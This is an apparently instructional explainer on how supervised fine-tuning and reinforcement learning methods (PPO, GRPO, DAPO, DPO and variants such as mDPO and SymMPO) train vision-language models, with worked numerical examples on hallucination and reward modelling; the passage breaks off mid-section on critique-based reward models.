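# Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning in vision-language models

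## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each train a vision-language model to do?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder. It takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption, a reading of a chart or an answer to a question about a photograph. Developers usually pretrain the model on large collections of images and text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to reproduce example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They then train the resulting SFT model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

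Both stages adjust the weights of the same network, often on similar images and questions. SFT trains the model to imitate answers from another source, while RL trains it to generate answers of its own that score highly.

### From image to answer

*Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how VLM designs have gradually converged on one layout, in which a pretrained image encoder feeds a pretrained language model. A small network between them, called the projector, translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can use.

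Take a photograph and the question "Where is this photo taken?", an example from Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. A sign in the picture welcomes visitors to Houston, Texas, and the reference answer infers that this is an airport in Houston. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, give a compact notation for what happens next. The encoder $E$ turns the image $x$ into a list of vectors $V = E(x)$, one for each patch of the picture. The projector $P$ maps each of those vectors into the space the language model uses for words, giving $Z = P(V)$. The language model $f$ then receives the projected patches followed by the question $q$, and processes the patches exactly as if they were tokens of text:

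$$p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\, \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

Here $a$ is an answer and $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the question as word vectors. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer. It generates an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

The parts can differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues use a projector of 50 million parameters to join an encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion, and train only the projector. The projector in LLaVA, an influential early VLM, is a single matrix (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a projector that also merges each 2×2 block of visual features into one token, so a 32×32 grid of features would reach the language model as 256 tokens.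 The language model has no other access to the picture, so it cannot recover any detail that the encoder and projector lose.

### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

The training data for SFT are triples of an image, a question and an example answer. For $N$ triples and model weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x_i, q_i, a_{i,<t})$$

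where $a_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the $i$-th example answer and $a_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The sum runs over answer tokens only. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of each token in the example, given the example's own earlier tokens. The model never has to write an answer of its own. Researchers in RL call this behaviour cloning, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes.

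Suppose the example answer is "An airport in Houston, Texas". If the model gives "airport" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives "Houston" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9. Training on this answer therefore mostly raises the probability of the word the model was least able to predict. The loss doesn't depend on why that word was hard to predict or on what the model would have written instead. Probability placed on "Dallas", which is false, raises the loss exactly as much as the same probability placed on the start of a different but true sentence.

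Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy every habit in the examples, including length, tone and layout. Lee and colleagues format each of their SFT answers with an empty space where step-by-step reasoning would go, which trains the model to answer at once. The source of the examples therefore matters a good deal. For LLaVA, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote 158,000 examples from captions and lists of object positions, without receiving the images.

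### How a correct example can teach guessing

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support, such as one that mentions an absent object, gives the wrong colour or miscounts. One source of hallucination is bad training data. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLHF-V* that captions scraped from the web and answers written by other models often mismatch their images, so a model trained to imitate them learns to hallucinate. Cleaner data should help reduce these errors.

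Correct examples can do it too, which is the more interesting problem. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* sets out the general argument. Let $h$ be something the demonstrator knew and the model does not, such as the lettering on the airport sign. A model that imitates as well as it can from what it does have, $s$, ends up with

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(a \mid h, s)\, p(h \mid s)$$

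Sampling an answer from this distribution is equivalent to picking a possible sign text at random, weighted by plausibility, and then answering as if that text had been legible. If every example answer about an airport names a city, the model will name a city every time without expressing doubt, even if the probabilities behind the answer are sensible.

Sun and colleagues apply the argument to images. The people or models who write the examples don't know what the VLM perceives in a picture, so imitating them trains it to speculate. Their smaller model took images at 256×256 pixels, and a person could easily read a distant sign that the encoder could not make out at that resolution. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, describe how this might work inside the model. When a training caption mentions an object too small or too hidden for the encoder to register, the model cannot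 link the word to anything visual, so it links it to the neighbouring words instead. Later, those words are enough to make the model mention the object. Zhai and colleagues trace such captions in LLaVA's data to GPT-4's instructions, which required it to include objects from human annotations that even people struggle to find in the picture.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same argument about text in a talk reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. His example was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If that fact was missing from the model's earlier training, fine-tuning on the right answer teaches the model to produce titles it has not learned.

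The fault lies in the mismatch between the examples and the model, not in SFT itself. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) makes this argument for text models and proposes restricting the factual content of SFT answers to what the base model can already support. A similar fix for images would be to include answers such as "the sign is too blurred to read" in the examples. According to The Decoder, Schulman objects that such examples teach a model how to express doubt but not when. To teach it when, the writer would need to know what visual information the model's encoder provides for each image, and would have to redo the work for each new encoder. This seems to be the real reason to add a reinforcement learning stage, which can score the answers the model itself produces from the visual information it actually receives.

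### What reinforcement learning rewards

In RL terms, the model is a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, q)$, a probability distribution over answers $y$ to an image $x$ and a question $q$. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) describe question answering in the usual RL framework in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*. The state is the image, the prompt and the tokens written so far, and each action is the choice of the next token. The reward $r(x, q, y)$ is a numerical score for the quality of the answer. The model usually receives it once, when the answer is complete.

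Training then seeks the policy that maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,q)\sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,q,y) \,\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,q)\sim D}\left[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\right]$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of answers sampled from the policy itself for images and questions from a dataset $D$. Training is called on-policy when the answers are sampled from the current model rather than taken from a fixed set. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is common but optional; Sun and colleagues say developers sometimes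 add it to keep the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward.

The reward $r$ in the formula can come from a rule that checks the final answer against a known one, which makes it a verifiable reward. It can also come from a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same image and question, with one marked as better. Several algorithms can optimize the objective. PPO and GRPO sample answers and score them, while DPO trains directly on preference pairs, without sampling answers or using a separate reward model.

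### One question through both stages

In the airport example, the encoder might convey that the image shows an airport but not convey the text on the sign. SFT trains the model on the whole example answer, "An airport in Houston, Texas", by raising the probability of every token in it.

In the RL stage, the model receives only the photograph and the question. It samples four answers, and a scorer gives 1 for the right place, 0.5 for a true answer that names no city, and 0 for anything false. The scores and probabilities below are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the model can give only these four answers.

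| Sampled answer | Score | Probability under the SFT model | Probability after some RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airport in Dallas, Texas | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| An airport | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| An airport in Houston, Texas | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A railway station | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.45, a gain of 0.20. The KL divergence between the two columns of probabilities is about 0.43. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.04, so the change is well worth making. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is about 0.43, which is more than the gain, so the policy does better if it stays the same.

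Always answering "Houston" would score highest on this one photograph, but over thousands of airport photographs with illegible signs it is nearly always wrong, while "An airport" reliably scores half a point. Under this scoring, naming a city scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above one half. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* claims more generally that RL rewards a model for matching its confidence to its knowledge, because overconfidence lowers reward. Here, that depends on the half point for "An airport". Without it, naming a city could never score worse, and RL would teach the model to guess, just as SFT did.

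The two stages also differ in how much information they give the model. An example answer provides a correction at every token and can contain words the model would never have produced. A score is a single number for a whole answer, and it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time. If all the sampled answers to a question get the same score, comparing them gives no training signal, so developers try to filter out such questions. The Qwen team sampled 16 answers to each candidate question involving images and discarded the questions for which all 16 were wrong. They also removed questions that the model being trained already got right more than 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues sample eight answers to each of 64 problems for every update. Half of their reward depends on a correct final answer, and the rest on including some reasoning in the required format.

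SFT usually comes first, mainly because it supplies a policy whose samples are good enough to be worth scoring. Qwen3-VL is trained with SFT, then distillation (further imitation, of stronger models), then RL. The Qwen team uses part of the RL stage to correct false assumptions left by SFT, with tasks such as reading unusual clock faces and counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures. Some models depart from this order. *Mage-VL* (2026) replaces fine-tuning on images with fine-tuning on text-only reasoning, then goes straight to RL with images.

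### A short history

RL from human feedback reached VLMs in 2023, when Sun and colleagues adapted it from text models. They paid crowdworkers to compare 10,000 pairs of answers, with instructions to prefer the one that hallucinated less, then trained a reward model on the choices and optimised the VLM against it with PPO. By the end of that year, *RLHF-V* had introduced a simpler method. Annotators corrected the hallucinated parts of each answer, and a variant of DPO trained the model directly on preference pairs made of the original and corrected versions. DPO then became the dominant approach, and the survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, lists more than a dozen variants, many of which replace human annotators with other models. Whether DPO counts as RL is partly a matter of taste, and Nguyen and colleagues treat it as an alternative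 to RL. DeepSeek-R1, a text model released in early 2025, learned to reason largely through rewards for checkably correct answers. Within weeks, projects such as R1-V, VLM-R1, MM-Eureka and Vision-R1 were applying the same method to images. Qwen3-VL, from late 2025, combines verifiable rewards with scores from models that grade answers in place of people, and *Visual-RFT++* (2026) extends reinforcement fine-tuning to VLMs that use tools.

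## How does the reinforcement learning stage change the model?

The RL stage changes a VLM in the same basic way as SFT, by making some tokens more probable and others less. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, expresses SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO as versions of one formula. Each update moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$, the direction that makes token $y_t$ more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. SFT uses a coefficient of 1 for every token of an example answer. The other methods compute it from a reward or a preference, and it can be negative, which makes the token less probable.

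### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to use each batch of samples for several updates, which under simpler methods often changed the policy so much that it broke. Applied to a VLM, one round goes like this:

1. The current model, saved as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes answers to a batch of images and questions.
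2. A rule or a reward model scores each answer.
3. A second network, the value model, estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. Comparing these estimates with the actual reward gives each token an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if things went better than expected.
4. The optimiser updates the policy several times on the same answers, and the next round begins.

The usual formula for the advantage is

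$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the image, the question and the tokens before $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the value model's estimate, and $r_t$ is the reward received at token $t$, usually zero until the last one. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how many later steps count, and $l$ indexes those steps. If the value model's estimate is 0.3 before the word "Dallas" and 0.1 after it, then with $\gamma = 1$, $\delta_t$ for that word is $-0.2$.

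PPO then maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,q,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,q,y_{<t})}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over the sampled tokens, $\rho_t$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and clip holds that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.30 stops earning anything once its probability passes 0.36. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If the probability of a good token has fallen by mistake, the objective still pulls it back at full strength.

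Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with a KL penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead scored 0.74, and a version with neither scored −0.39. Developers of language models generally use both. The clip limits how far the model moves in one round, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the SFT model in total, usually by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each token.

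### GRPO

The value model is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO does without it. The model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

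Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. The objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\, \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, k_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions and their sampled groups, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for token $t$ of that answer. The KL penalty, with strength $\beta$, now sits in the objective instead of the reward. Its per-token estimate is $k_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's.

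Suppose a model samples five answers to a question with a checkable answer, such as how many chairs a photograph shows, and they earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of $0.6/0.49 \approx +1.22$ and each wrong one $-0.4/0.49 \approx -0.82$. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives +1.10 and −0.73.) Every token of a right answer becomes more probable, including any false remark about the picture that comes before the right count. GRPO with one score per answer cannot single out that remark, though PPO's value model could in principle.

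Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Some developers add a small reward for correct formatting. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 0.1. If all five answers are wrong and two have the right format, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are again +1.22 and −0.82. Training then pushes the model towards correct formatting as strongly as it would have pushed it towards correct counting.

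### When there is nothing to learn

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing apart from the KL penalty. With a right-or-wrong reward and a probability $p$ of answering correctly, the chance that $G$ independent samples include both right and wrong answers is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of a correct answer, $p$ | 5 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
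|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The table also applies to very easy questions if $p$ is replaced with $1-p$. This helps explain why GRPO usually draws more samples per question than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. DeepSeekMath used 64 samples per question.

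Yu and colleagues trained four VLMs on questions that involve diagrams, charts and other images, and argue that the weaker models learned little from RL because nearly all of their answers were wrong. Running SFT first can help by raising $p$, the chance that an answer is correct. Even a modest rise, from 0.05 to 0.2, nearly triples the share of useful groups of five answers.

### What DAPO changes

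*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, modifies GRPO for models that reason at length before answering. Its starting point was a plain GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter text model, which scored 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model.

They drop the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. They also clip the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one asymmetrically, at 0.2 below 1 and 0.28 above. Under the usual ceiling of 0.2 above, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit because its ceiling is 1.08. The higher ceiling lets the unlikely token rise to 0.0128, and this small difference compounds over rounds. If the token rose exactly to the ceiling each round, it would need 22 rounds to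 climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. They keep the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

The change in DAPO with the largest measured effect is dynamic sampling, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and samples new questions until the batch is full. DAPO also gives every token equal weight, whereas GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less. It also softens the penalty for answers that exceed the length limit. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 50%. Dynamic sampling, added last, accounted for the final eight points. Because the team added the changes in only one order, the individual gains only roughly indicate what each change would do alone.

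Discarding a group does not help the model learn to answer the hard question that produced it. At $p = 0.05$ with five samples per group, DAPO discards 77% of groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO therefore concentrates training on moderately difficult questions, and instead spends extra samples on the hard ones. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter and gives extra weight to the rare correct answers that remain.

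DAPO's advantage over GRPO extends only partly to images. Yu and colleagues found that on the strongest of their four models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO averaged 56.0% across four visual mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 54.2%. On the weakest, Qwen2-VL-2B, DAPO averaged 31.0% and GRPO 31.4%.

### DPO

DPO starts from the same objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, and solves it on paper. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known result for the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

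$$\pi^*(y \mid x,q) = \frac{1}{Z(x,q)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,q)\, \exp\big(r(x,q,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal probability of each answer is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward and divided by $Z(x,q)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. With the scores from the airport example and $\beta = 0.5$, Dallas falls from 0.5 to about 0.23 and the railway station from 0.1 to 0.05, while "an airport" rises from 0.3 to 0.38 and Houston from 0.1 to 0.34. A real model has too many possible answers to compute $Z$.

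Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,q)} + \beta \log Z(x,q)$$

They then assume, following the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two rewards and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same $Z(x,q)$, so it cancels. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that needs only a preference pair and two models:

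$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,q)}\right)$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training makes the preferred answer $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as before and the rejected one $e^3 \approx 20$ times less probable. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.47. The size of each update depends on how wrong the current ranking is, so this pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

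The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, 0.47, as any other pair with that difference, even though the preferred answer has become less probable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *mDPO* that this happens in practice with VLMs.

### Lowering the loss without the image

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a hallucination test in which GPT-4 grades the answers, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

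A simple identity helps to explain this:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x,q) = \log \pi(y \mid q) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x,q)}{\pi(y \mid q)}$$

The first term measures how plausible the answer is from the question alone. The second, which *PEA-DPO* (2026) calls the image-based likelihood ratio, measures how much the picture adds. DPO's margin is a sum of changes in both terms, and the loss depends only on the total. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be shorter, more cautious or better written, the model can widen the margin through the first term alone. In the airport example, it could learn that answers without a city are usually preferred, and never use the picture to tell when a city would be right.

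Preference pairs can even make the model rely less on the image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested VLMs on questions where an image and a text passage gave conflicting evidence. The model tended to follow whichever came last. After DPO training that preferred the factual answer over the answer supported by a misleading image, the model followed misleading images less often, but it relied on the text even more than before when the text came last.

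### Comparing one answer under two images

The remedy in *mDPO* is an extra loss in which the answer stays fixed and the image varies:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x',q)}\right)$$

Here $x'$ is a random crop of $x$ covering less than 20% of the picture. If training changes the answer's probability by the same factor under both images, the margin is zero and this loss stays at 0.69, so a preference learned from text alone does not reduce it. A third loss, the anchor, penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability below the reference model's.

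On MMHalBench, Bunny scored 2.28 out of 6 when trained with DPO and 2.96 with mDPO. Removing the image comparison from mDPO lowered the score to 2.36, and removing the anchor lowered it to 2.50, so most of the gain depends on having both. Human experts comparing the two models' answers judged DPO's better in only 11% of cases. About half of the gain comes from questions with a false premise about the picture, one of the benchmark's eight question types. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the mDPO model mentioned 67.4% of the objects actually present, against 74.1% for DPO, so some of the drop in hallucination may come from saying less.

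The image comparison has a mathematical flaw, because DPO relies on $Z(x,q)$ cancelling, and $Z(x,q)$ and $Z(x',q)$ do not cancel when the images differ. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) restores the cancellation by finding a similar image $x'$ with its own correct answer $y'$. Its method, SymMPO, trains the model to prefer $y$ to $y'$ for the first image and $y'$ to $y$ for the second. This also blocks the text shortcut, because any change that favours $y$ regardless of the image raises one loss by more than it lowers the other.

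They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same data:

| Training | Object-HalBench: answers with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination | AMBER: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% |

Liu and colleagues found that plain DPO beats mDPO on Object-HalBench, which tests long descriptions. They suspect the cause is their preference data, which they built from captions that skip fine visual detail. Wang and colleagues used the same base model with different preference pairs, and mDPO did better on that benchmark, scoring 35.7% against 49.0% for DPO (lower is better). The results differ more between the two datasets than between the two losses, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters at least as much as the choice of loss.

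A rejected image can also be too easy to spot. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, argue that images generated from a caption or retrieved from a database differ from the original in style and background, so the model can learn to reject them without checking the relevant detail. They instead use an image editor to change one object, attribute or relation and leave the rest alone. They then show the model both images at once and instruct it to answer about the first or the second. Because both answers now share the same input, $Z$ cancels again.

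### What on-policy pairs change

DPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs. The 10,000 pairs in *mDPO* came from a collection of answers by 12 VLMs, whereas Liu and colleagues started from answers sampled from the model they were about to train. Answers from other models may contain errors that the trained model would never make, and lowering the probability of those errors doesn't correct the mistakes it does make.

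This stage can also harm the model. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer shifts probability towards whatever was already most likely, which makes the model overconfident. They therefore take most rejected answers from the current model and reduce a rejected answer's term in the loss when its probability is already low.

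Preferred answers have a similar problem. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability by a term that grows with the reward, so an excellent answer that the reference model would almost never write stays improbable unless its reward is very large. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, OPA-DPO has GPT-4V correct the model's own answers, then runs a short round of SFT on the corrections before DPO so that the model is more likely to write them.

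Even pairs sampled from the SFT model become less representative of the model's outputs as training changes it. *DeepSeekMath* tested this with a simpler method, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Early in training, sampling from the current model worked about as well as sampling once from the SFT model, but later it worked clearly better. The experiment used text-only mathematics, but the reasoning applies equally to images.

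### Is DPO reinforcement learning?

Whether DPO counts as RL depends on whether RL is defined by its procedure or its objective. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as "RL-free" and also say that it implicitly optimises the same objective as RL from human feedback. Both statements are correct. Authors who define RL by its procedure, in which a model acts, receives a reward and adjusts, exclude DPO, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and Nguyen and colleagues do. Defining RL by its objective allows DPO to be included. Yu and colleagues' survey puts DPO and RL from human feedback in one alignment stage, which it says typically involves RL. Sampling fresh pairs from the current model during DPO also makes its procedure more like RL.

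Whether RL beats SFT can depend on which methods count as RL. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 72-billion-parameter VLM in several ways and tested it on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. SFT scored 71.8%, DPO 71.1%, PPO 71.4% and GRPO 72.8%, so only GRPO beat SFT. To interpret any such comparison, it helps to know whether the model being trained wrote the answers, whether it kept writing new ones as it changed, and what scored them. For example, a result from DPO on a fixed set of pairs is evidence about learning from comparisons, but it is little evidence about whether a model improves by trial and error.

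### Freezing or training the image encoder

In the formulas above, $\theta$ can include all of the VLM's weights or only some of them. Developers who freeze part of the model usually freeze the image encoder.

When the encoder is frozen, it produces the same patch vectors for each picture before and after RL, so training can only change how the projector and language model use them. Freezing also saves compute, because the software can compute the vectors once and reuse them for every sampled answer, every update and the reference model. It makes experiments easier to interpret, since any improvement must come from the projector or language model.

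Training the encoder lets the reward change the visual features, so the encoder could start to preserve details it used to discard, such as faint lettering. It cannot restore lettering that was lost when the software shrank the photograph. The reward is also a weak signal for training the encoder, because a single score for the whole answer has to pass back through the language model and the projector first. Changes that help with chart questions may damage features that other tasks need, and the KL penalty protects those features only indirectly, because it constrains the answers to the training questions and not the features. Whether the encoder improves in practice has to be tested.

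Developers also have options between freezing the encoder and training it fully. They can give it a lower learning rate, or use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Wang and colleagues used LoRA for both DPO and mDPO.

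## Where does the reward come from, and how well does it track human judgement?

PPO and GRPO need a score for every answer, while DPO needs pairs of answers with the better one marked. A rule can check an answer to how many chairs a photograph shows. No simple rule can grade a description of the same photograph, so developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between descriptions and use it to score new ones.

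### From comparisons to scores

Annotators usually compare two answers instead of scoring each one. Reward models learn scores from these comparisons using the same Bradley–Terry model as DPO, in which the probability that people prefer the first answer is $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the first and second answers.

Suppose a reward model gives "An airport" a score of 1.2 and "An airport in Dallas, Texas" a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88% and a difference of 3 to 95%. Training minimises

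$$L_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,q,y_w) - r(x,q,y_l)\big)$$

over the preference pairs, where $r$ is the reward model's score. If the annotator did choose "An airport", the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were the other way round, it would be 1.31, and the pair would push on the weights nearly three times as hard.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for one photograph doesn't change it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 can therefore mean different things for different questions. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but it does affect comparisons of raw scores across questions.

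The difference between two answers' scores reflects how many annotators agree on which is better, rather than how much better it is. If 73% of annotators prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1. A trivial mistake that everyone notices can therefore lower an answer's score more than a serious one that only a careful annotator catches.

A reward model also learns anything else that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. Li, Fan and colleagues trained one on caption pairs where a person wrote the preferred caption and a VLM wrote the rejected one. The model learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help it choose between two answers written by VLMs. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, and the captions it picked contained more hallucinations than captions picked at random.

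### A single score: LLaVA-RLHF

The simplest reward model is a VLM whose output layer is replaced by a scalar head, a small layer that produces one number instead of a probability for each token. Sun and colleagues used this design in 2023 for LLaVA-RLHF, applying the head to the model's vector for the last token of the answer.

Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers from the team's own SFT model. When two answers tied on hallucination, the workers chose the more helpful one. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

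The reward model also started from the SFT model. In early experiments it sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers, presumably because it had the same difficulty reading images as the policy. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model, but not the policy, extra text about each image, both in training and when scoring. For most images this text was five captions, and for some questions it was three written explanations of the answer.

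They also added two penalties by hand. The first applied to wrong choices on about 22,000 of the RL questions, which were yes/no or multiple-choice with known answers. The second grew with the number of tokens, because RL had lengthened the answers, and longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. This early VLM reward therefore already combined a learned score, a rule and a correction for a known bias.

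### A critique before the score: MM-RLHF

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements on a larger scale. They started with 10 million examples, grouped them by image similarity and sampled about 30,000 questions, including some about videos and some that test safety. Strong models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the answers. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers and wrote down their reasons. Eight researchers supported them, and experts checked the work periodically. Questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each to annotate, on average.

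A tie between answers yields no preference pair, so the annotators wrote a correct answer when all the answers were poor and inserted an error into one when all were good. The result was over 120,000 pairs. These carry less information than 120,000 separate comparisons would, because a single ranking of four answers gives up to six pairs.

A scalar head makes no use of the written reasons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore trained their reward model to write a critique $c$ of each answer and then score the answer with the critique in view. The critique part uses the ordinary SFT loss on critique tokens. The scoring part is the Bradley–Terry loss with the critiques added:

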